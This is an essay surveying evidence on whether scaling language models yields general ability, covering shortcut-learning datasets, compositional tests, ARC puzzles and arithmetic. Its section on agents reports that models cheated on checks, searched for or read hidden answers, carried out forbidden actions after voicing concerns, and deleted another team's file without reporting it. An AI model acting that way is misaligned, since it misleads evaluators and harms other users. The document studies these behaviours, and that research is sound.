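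Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, if it was basically a bigger GPT-3. Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he also expected them to find many. They disagreed about what such failures would mean. Alexander noted that GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than GPT-2 and reasoned better, and that the brain might be 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, by an estimate he called irresponsible. The failures of two small systems, one better than the other, did not show that a much larger one would fail. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but the result illustrates his point that a mind can fail such questions without missing any component that adults have.

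In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus answered that he had offered the failures as evidence, not proof. He gave a 90% chance that human-level general AI would need a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it would need symbol manipulation, and he put Alexander's figures at 60% and 34%. He accepted bets on both questions, but nobody can settle them until people agree that such an AI exists.

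The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last. He added that even a model that did so would not thereby be shown to be approaching general intelligence. This view is defensible, but anyone who holds it must have other reasons for doubting the models, since no result on the trick questions would change their mind.

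### The image bet

Alexander did make a bet with one of his readers, Vitor, about images. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, often put the right objects in a picture but mixed up which belonged where. Alexander expected larger models to fix this soon, while Vitor thought a true solution would require solving AI as a whole. They bet $100 on whether, by June 2025, a model given ten tries at each of five prompts could produce at least one accurate image for three of them. One prompt called for a stained glass library scene in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder.

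That September, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (Alexander, 2022) prematurely claimed victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. A reader's later check, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, found that Imagen 3 managed every prompt except the stained glass one. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reported that DALL-E 3 and Midjourney still fell short in January 2024, but that ChatGPT 4o succeeded before the deadline. *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (Marcus, 2025) agreed that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming the specific bet, but denied that image models had mastered compositionality, the building of wholes from their parts.

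Both were right, because a model could win the bet without drawing the scenes reliably. A model that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. Developers could also change anything about their models, so the bet didn't test the effect of size alone. Still, Vitor had expected that solving the problem would require solving AI as a whole, but it took three years of ordinary product development.

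## Diagnostic datasets: shortcuts behind high benchmark scores

The trick questions that Marcus and Davis collected showed that a model could fail, but not how often or why. Other researchers guessed at a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a dataset for the wrong reason, and then built a large set of test cases on which the rule gives wrong answers. The best-known results come from 2018 and 2019, before GPT-3. Critics kept citing them for years because the results suggested that rising benchmark scores meant less than they seemed to.

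### Right answers without the premise

Much of this work used natural-language inference, in which a model uses a premise to decide whether a hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). The main training sets were SNLI, from 2015, and the more varied MultiNLI. Their creators paid online workers to read a premise and write one hypothesis of each kind. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock, the neutral one was that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for any of the sticks.

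Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Since the label depends on the premise, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it scored 67%, compared with about 34% for that guess. On MultiNLI it scored 52% to 54%, compared with 35%.

The classifier had learned the workers' habits, which the paper calls annotation artifacts. To contradict a premise, workers often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write something that had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". "Cat" signaled a contradiction, probably because many captions described dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example turned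 two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues, using only the hypotheses, beat the score from always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artifacts in datasets written by language models. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing has patterns in common.

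A dataset can contain a shortcut that the best systems do not use. To check whether they used SNLI's, Gururangan and colleagues split its test set into easy examples, which their classifier got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93% on the easy examples and 73% on the hard ones. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. That is fair, but 73% is still far above chance with three labels, so the system was using the premise much of the time. The hard examples may also be misleading, because removing examples with one artifact can create another. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if one removes the contradictions containing "no", the word then appears mostly with the other two labels.

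### HANS and the doctor who was paid

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested the suspicion that models use shortcuts, such as assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. That rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor". A narrower version accepts only unbroken runs of words from the premise, so it wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The narrowest version accepts only complete clauses or phrases, so it wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

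The team generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, from templates. The suspected rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They chose the vocabulary so that any of the people could plausibly do any of the actions, which kept a model from succeeding by guessing what usually happens. They tested four networks trained on MultiNLI. Random guessing would score 50% in each of the last three columns.

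| Network | Standard MultiNLI test | Shared words, rule wrong | Unbroken run of words, rule wrong | Complete clause or phrase, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (receives a grammatical analysis) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT scored 95% or more where the rule gave the right answer, but it was wrong on every passive sentence like the one about the doctor. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Online workers averaged 76%, after the team had excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. However, the workers were about equally accurate whether or not the rule worked, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain the models' lopsided errors.

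The networks could do well on the training data without learning a better rule. MultiNLI's training set had 2,158 examples that supported the shared-words rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, which is another easy clue. That leaves 128 examples out of 392,702, or about one in 3,000, so a network could get all of them wrong and still do almost as well in training. Branwen's case for scaling depended on networks eventually learning such rare distinctions to reduce the last bit of loss, which BERT had not done here.

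But the same network could learn the distinction from different data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, enlarging it by about 8%, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS, and its score on the standard test did not fall. BERT had also done well on another researcher's grammar tests, which require telling subjects from objects. The failure came mostly from training on MultiNLI, so HANS is poor evidence that networks of this kind cannot represent who paid whom.

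Retraining did not always teach BERT a general rule. McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment while leaving out some sentence types, to see whether BERT had only memorised the templates. It handled some of the missing types well, and almost always recognised, for example, that "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not establish that the lawyer saw the banker. But when the added examples included passives only where the hypothesis did not follow, BERT apparently replaced one shortcut with another and rejected every passive where the hypothesis did follow, although it had got all of these right before.

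### Arguments and the word "not"

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two unstated assumptions connects them. One example claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The model must choose between assuming that other search engines do not redirect to Google and assuming that all of them do. BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average of untrained people. Niven and Kao found this suspicious in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), because the task seems to require knowing what Google is and how choice relates to monopoly.

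They found that the wording of the options often gave away the answer. In 64% of the questions, exactly one option contained "not", and that option was right 61% of the time. Someone who followed this clue and guessed on the remaining questions would score about 57% overall. BERT reached 71% in its best run when it saw only the options, with no claim or reason, so it was evidently combining many such clues.

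Niven and Kao then removed the clues by adding a copy of each question with the claim reversed. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other option becomes correct. Each option is right once and wrong once, so a model can't find the answer from an option's wording alone. BERT's best score on the balanced test was 53%, and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

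This is strong evidence about BERT after training on the task's 1,210 examples, which were full of misleading clues, but it doesn't show what a network with more or better training would learn. Niven and Kao also noticed that BERT relied less on "not" than weaker networks and more on subtle combinations of clues. They warned that controls like theirs become more important as models get stronger. A larger network might learn to follow arguments or find a shortcut nobody has thought of, and its score on the original test would go up either way.

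### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a general account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), defining them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. The problem affects images as well as text. McCoy and colleagues mention a network that recognised monkeys in ordinary photographs but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars appeared with people in its training data. Ordinary test examples do not reveal such a rule, because they come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommended testing models on data from other sources.

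Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. If a dataset's hypotheses followed from their premises exactly when all their words appeared in the premise, a model that understands passives and a model that only checks for shared words would both score 100%, and nothing in the data would favour the first. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting values. The copies scored almost the same on standard tests but diverged on tests designed to resemble real use.

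Both accounts explain why a high score can mislead, but neither implies that scale cannot help. As with the two coins, more data can show which rule is correct only if they are more varied. Large web collections are more varied than SNLI, but nobody could predict which wrong rules they would eliminate.

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that unreliable and biased systems already scored so highly on benchmarks that better systems had little room to show an improvement. That year Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued more broadly in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no fixed dataset can measure general ability, even with its shortcuts removed, because a finite set of tasks cannot represent everything. These criticisms weakened the benchmark evidence for scaling,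 including GPT-3's results, but gave no reason to think that larger models would stop improving.

### Old failures and newer models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman also objected that many papers cited the failures of old models as if they were failures of current ones. He had led the creation of SNLI and co-authored the paper that exposed its artifacts, so he had no obvious wish to excuse weak tests.

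Bowman's main example was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and leading systems' scores fell sharply. These systems had not been pretrained on a large body of general text. Bowman compared the best of them with two later pretrained models. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

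| Model | Year | Standard SQuAD | With misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

The shortfall from a perfect score on the altered passages had fallen from 61 points to 31 in two years. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also sampled ten of the papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Readers of the literature would therefore compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of older ones. He noted that researchers have a reason to reproduce earlier successes with each new model but rarely retest earlier failures.

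Another complaint was about test sets made entirely of questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models do badly whatever their ability. Careful people disagree with the majority answer on some questions, so one could build a test on which a careful person would also score zero. Bowman criticised "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" for citing results on similarly filtered data as evidence that models understood nothing. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

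This criticism applies less to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues chose its sentences to test a hypothesis about shortcuts rather than by collecting BERT's mistakes. They also tested the leading model of the time. But their result still went out of date, and anyone who cited it against GPT-3 in 2021 needed to show that GPT-3 made the same errors.

Pretrained models had narrowed these gaps by 2021 but had not closed them. XLNet still lost 20 points when misleading sentences appeared, and BERT did better than the older networks on much of HANS but stayed far below chance. On a small commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%. It is hard to say how much of this progress came from scale, because the newer models were also trained differently. But size alone had not solved the problem in 2020. GPT-3, which was about 1,600 times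 larger than the BERT model tested on HANS, did little better than chance at inference with only a few examples in its prompt.

### Test questions in the training data

Models trained on web text may also score well because they have seen the test questions. Benchmark questions and answers are often online, and a model that has memorised some of them gets a score that overstates its ability. Suppose a model can answer half of all new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. It will score 60%, because it gets the memorised fifth right and half of the rest.

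Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and they could not afford to train the model again. They compared its scores on affected and unaffected questions and found little difference on most benchmarks.

Researchers can check for memorisation and surface shortcuts by altering a benchmark in ways that should not matter, or by removing information that a model needs. Rewording questions in Corr2Cause and deleting information from CLadder, both tests of causal reasoning, exposed inflated scores. The CLadder results came from leading models of 2026, which were much more capable than BERT, so scale and better training had not eliminated the problem.

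An agent with internet access can search for the answer during a test, so it does not need to have memorised it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

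### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Reasoning models and agents train on tasks that a program can check. This gives them a new kind of shortcut, because an attempt that passes the checks without solving the problem earns the same score as one that solves it. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. To measure it, Efroni plants opportunities to cheat in computer tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. McCoy and colleagues measured the shared-words rule in much the same way.

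In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five leading models it examined cheated at least sometimes in its tests of hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it counted an action as cheating if the action went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. It treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

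These failures differ from BERT's. BERT showed no sign of using the distinction between paying and being paid when it judged sentences. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in AISI's tests and then carried them out anyway. A model that cheats may understand the task and even be able to do it honestly, so a high cheating rate is stronger evidence of unreliable behaviour than of missing ability.

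Cheating does inflate scores, however. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined the logs of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. When they were not told to avoid cheating, the models passed about two-fifths of the tasks on average but solved only about a quarter of the tasks honestly. Some searched the web for published solutions, and some read the answers from files in the test system. Explicit warnings greatly reduced cheating, but several models still cheated under the strictest one. The study shows that the scores were too high, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the skill, because they still solved some tasks honestly.

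The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

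The rates vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates of some of the most capable models count against the idea that stronger models must cheat more. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale, because the developers also trained their models differently.

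How often agents cheat also depends on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents based on models that rarely cheated when working alone.

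## Controlled tests of new combinations and new puzzles

Datasets such as HANS showed that networks often learn a different rule from the one their makers intended. Cognitive scientists had an older concern that a network could learn every word of a language and still fail when two familiar words first appeared together. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations compositional generalisation. To test it, they trained networks from scratch on small artificial languages, so they knew exactly which combinations each network had seen, which outsiders could not know about GPT-3.

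### Systematicity

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity and argued that neural networks could not explain it. They held that the mind builds thoughts from reusable symbols according to rules about structure, so whatever lets it form one of these thoughts also lets it form the other. A network can learn one sentence without the other, depending on its training. They thought that any network that turned out to be systematic would be so either by luck or because it implemented a symbolic system. Their argument is about what a design guarantees, so one network passing one test does not refute it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence from the next thirty years as inconclusive.

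### "Jump twice"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, which became a standard test in the debate, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). The dataset pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions that carry them out. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. When Lake and Baroni randomly split the commands into training and test sets, their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right.

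They then chose which commands to use for training and which for testing. In one experiment, the network saw "jump" only on its own, paired with JUMP, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of longer command, including "walk twice". The test used longer commands containing "jump". A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean will answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. The best network answered only 1.2% of the test commands correctly.

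The same experiment with "turn left" gave a score of about 90%, because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network was trained to produce it in longer sequences. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure on "jump" to a real bias in the training data, where "jump" never combined with anything. People would still assume that "jump" behaves like other verbs, but nothing led these networks to treat it that way.

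Lake and Baroni also trained networks on commands that needed at most 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best score was about 21%.

*Jump to better conclusions* argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. It proposes the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions, and networks that do well on SCAN can still do badly on this task. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and João Loula tested networks on commands such as "jump around right", in which every word had already appeared in other combinations. The networks generalised considerably better, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

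Lake and Baroni thought this weakness probably helped explain why neural networks need such large training sets. A person who learns the adjective "daxy" can immediately use it in any number of sentences, while a network may have to see many sentences that contain it. This is a strong point about efficiency but a weaker argument against scaling, since a developer with enough text can supply the missing examples.

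### COGS and its notation

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used a test closer to English. A network had to translate sentences into logical formulas, and the test set contained familiar words and structures in new combinations. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in the training sentences but as an object in the test. Standard networks scored 96% to 99% on sentences like those in training and 16% to 35% on the new combinations. Scores varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between copies of a network that differed only in their random starting values.

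COGS has 21 types of new combination, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) separates them by difficulty. Most are lexical, meaning the network has to put a known word into a known sentence pattern. Three are structural and need a pattern that never appeared in training. For example, a network that has seen "the cake on the plate" only as an object must interpret it as a subject, which almost no network could do.

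Part of that failure came from the test's notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect scores. For instance, COGS labels each variable with the position of a word in the sentence, so a network could interpret a longer sentence correctly and still fail because the formula requires labels it has rarely produced.

### Scale, prompting or training

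In 2022 Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested whether larger models handle new combinations better in tasks like COGS. When they fine-tuned models of up to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones usually did no better than the smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Results from few-shot prompting improved with size, up to 540 billion parameters, but were generally worse than those from fine-tuning much smaller models.

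Changing the prompt made far more difference. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues also introduced least-to-most prompting. Its worked examples show the model how to split a command into shorter ones, translate the shortest first and build up the full answer. On SCAN's length test, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on code scored about 17% with ordinary few-shot prompting, 16% with a chain of thought and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. An earlier version of the model reached only 61% with the same method, so the model mattered too. A similar approach by Andrew Drozdov and colleagues scored about 99% on COGS.

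These successes show that a large pretrained model can compose when someone explains how, but not that it could learn to do so from SCAN's own training set, which was the original question. The researchers supplied the method of decomposition, and the models had already been trained on many sentences containing "jump" and "twice" before they were given SCAN.

Lake and Baroni addressed that in 2023 by changing how they trained a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Each training episode contained a few example commands and a new one to carry out. Word meanings changed between episodes, so "jump" might mean JUMP in one and WALK in the next. The network therefore couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to work out each meaning from the examples, then apply it to the new command. It got at least 99.7% right on the "jump" test and about 99% on COGS's lexical types, but scored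 zero on longer SCAN sequences and COGS's structural types.

Training design solved the "jump" test without scale, and prompting a strong pretrained model solved the length test. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that neither network is systematic by design, and the scores of zero support them. But their argument gave engineers no reason to expect ordinary transformers to keep failing these tasks.

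### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had a broader complaint about tests of AI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

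(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task differs from what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it learns from. If two programs with the same priors learn to play a game equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

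The definition matters for scaling because more training data raises the bottom of the fraction as well as the top. But Chollet's full version measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can calculate in general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The definition is also less useful to someone who only wants to know whether a model can do a job or do harm, since that depends on the model's skill, however it was acquired.

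### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second grid is the same, except that black areas completely enclosed by green lines are now yellow. Shapes with a gap stay unfilled. The new grid is larger and has more shapes, and the solver has to colour every cell correctly.

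The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old puzzles should not help much. Solving them takes only basic ideas about objects, counting and shape, but they are not trivial. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, while 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set.

Early results supported Chollet. GPT-3 solved essentially none of the puzzles when asked directly, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 contest scored 20% with a program that searched for rules. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best scores then stayed around 34% until early 2024, although the largest language models had grown more than 10,000-fold. This was some of the best evidence against the more-of-the-same claim, because the test stayed the same while the models grew. The evidence was imperfect, since language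 models received the grids as rows of digits, which makes an enclosed area harder to spot.

Scores jumped in December 2024, when an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the cost of the 88% run at $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 per puzzle. Chollet called o3 a real breakthrough but said that more computing power could not have got the same results from GPT-4. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of the public training puzzles, which is legitimate but means the format was familiar.

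### ARC-AGI-2

Chollet had by then co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC Prize (2025) said that its tests reveal gaps that "scaling up" does not automatically close. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. Nine or ten people tried each one, so this shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not that a typical person would solve nearly all of them.

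The released version of o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists three Google and Anthropic models from that month above 92%.

Small systems also improved. Contest entries run offline with limited computing power, so the largest models cannot compete. The winning entry scored 24% in 2025, at $0.20 per puzzle according to ARC Prize, and 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The network is less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, yet its score is more than ten times o3's. A system built for these puzzles evidently did not need to be large, though the same small network could not also write software or prove theorems.

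The puzzles may also have become less novel to the models. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour names for the digits in its input, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This suggests that ARC material was well represented in its training data. The test puzzles are private, so the model could not have memorised their answers, but practice on thousands of similar puzzles is the kind of experience that Chollet's definition discounts.

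### Melanie Mitchell on abstraction

A right answer can also come from the wrong rule. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied this most closely. (She is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper.) In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell traced decades of overconfident forecasts to four fallacies. People assume that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, and that what is easy for people must be easy for machines. They let words such as "understand" or "learn" exaggerate what a program does. And they treat intelligence as separate from the body. The warning about narrow tasks was fair for chess programs, but it applies less well to a model as versatile as GPT-3.

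Mitchell's later experiments are more informative than the list. She published ConceptARC with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard in 2023. It is a set of ARC-style puzzles in 16 groups, each built around one concept, such as "inside" or "above and below". A solver who grasps the concept should do well on all the puzzles in that group. People got 91% right, and GPT-4 got 33% in a follow-up with a fuller prompt.

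By 2025 o3 matched people's accuracy when it received the grids as text. Mitchell and colleagues then asked models and people to state the rule they had used. The models' rules relied on surface features more often than people's did, even when the models' answers were correct. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but they often stated the right rule and then applied it badly. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the concepts in text and underestimate it in images.

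A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard such failures are to interpret. In one puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", so "ijk" should change to "ijl". Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet, and the models' scores dropped much more than people's. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet. They pointed out that GPT-4 solved the problems when it could write and run code. The original scores are consistent with both this explanation and Mitchell and Lewis's.

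### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced static puzzles with small turn-based games. A player of ARC-AGI-3 isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures intelligence by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game the first time they play it. This is the closest ARC has come to Chollet's definition of intelligence, since each move is a unit of experience.

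Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The scoring rule made the results look worse than simple success rates would have. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, the score depends on the square of a model's efficiency relative to a person's, so a model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%.

The test setup also affected scores. In the standard setup, a model keeps any notes it writes but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material tripled its score. ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that a setup without company-specific settings makes for fair comparisons. It has since published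 results for both setups.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted setup seems the fairer test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because human players do not forget their reasoning after every move. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, and Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. Even on that setup, scores rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months.

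ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, however, which would have paid for some 1,470 human attempts, since testers earned about $13 per game before bonuses.

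Astra's notes recorded each game's objects and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, took this as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models, but asked how robust the ability is. The model invented and used symbols although nobody had built a symbolic component into this setup, which counts against the claim that engineers must supply one.

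The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, whose analysis Chollet reviewed, called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Chollet had predicted that leading models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. A forum discussion involving intenex quotes him as saying that progress was about twice as fast as he had expected.

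ARC Prize still maintained in March that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. Its test results support this for text prediction, which barely raised scores for four years. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which also use more computing power, then raised them very quickly. Whether Astra is as intelligent as a person by Chollet's 2019 definition remains unsettled, because counting moves leaves out what each player had before the game began, including Astra's vast training set and a person's childhood learning and whatever abilities evolution provided.

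## Arithmetic, commonsense and multi-step reasoning across model sizes

Language models also seemed to gain little from size on mathematics problems, as they had on ARC-AGI-1. In 2021 two groups each tested small and large models on the same problems and extrapolated from the scores to estimate how large a model would have to be to do well. Both estimates were far larger than any existing model. These results gave people who doubted scaling better evidence than a list of blunders, because they measured the effect of size directly.

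### Sums with more digits

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each kind, with worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer, as these scores from *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) show.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% |

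A child who can add three-digit numbers by carrying can add five-digit numbers the same way, so the drop suggested that GPT-3 had not properly learned the method. But memory does not explain its successes either. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. They also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than memory. Size also helped a great deal. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of every other kind of problem.

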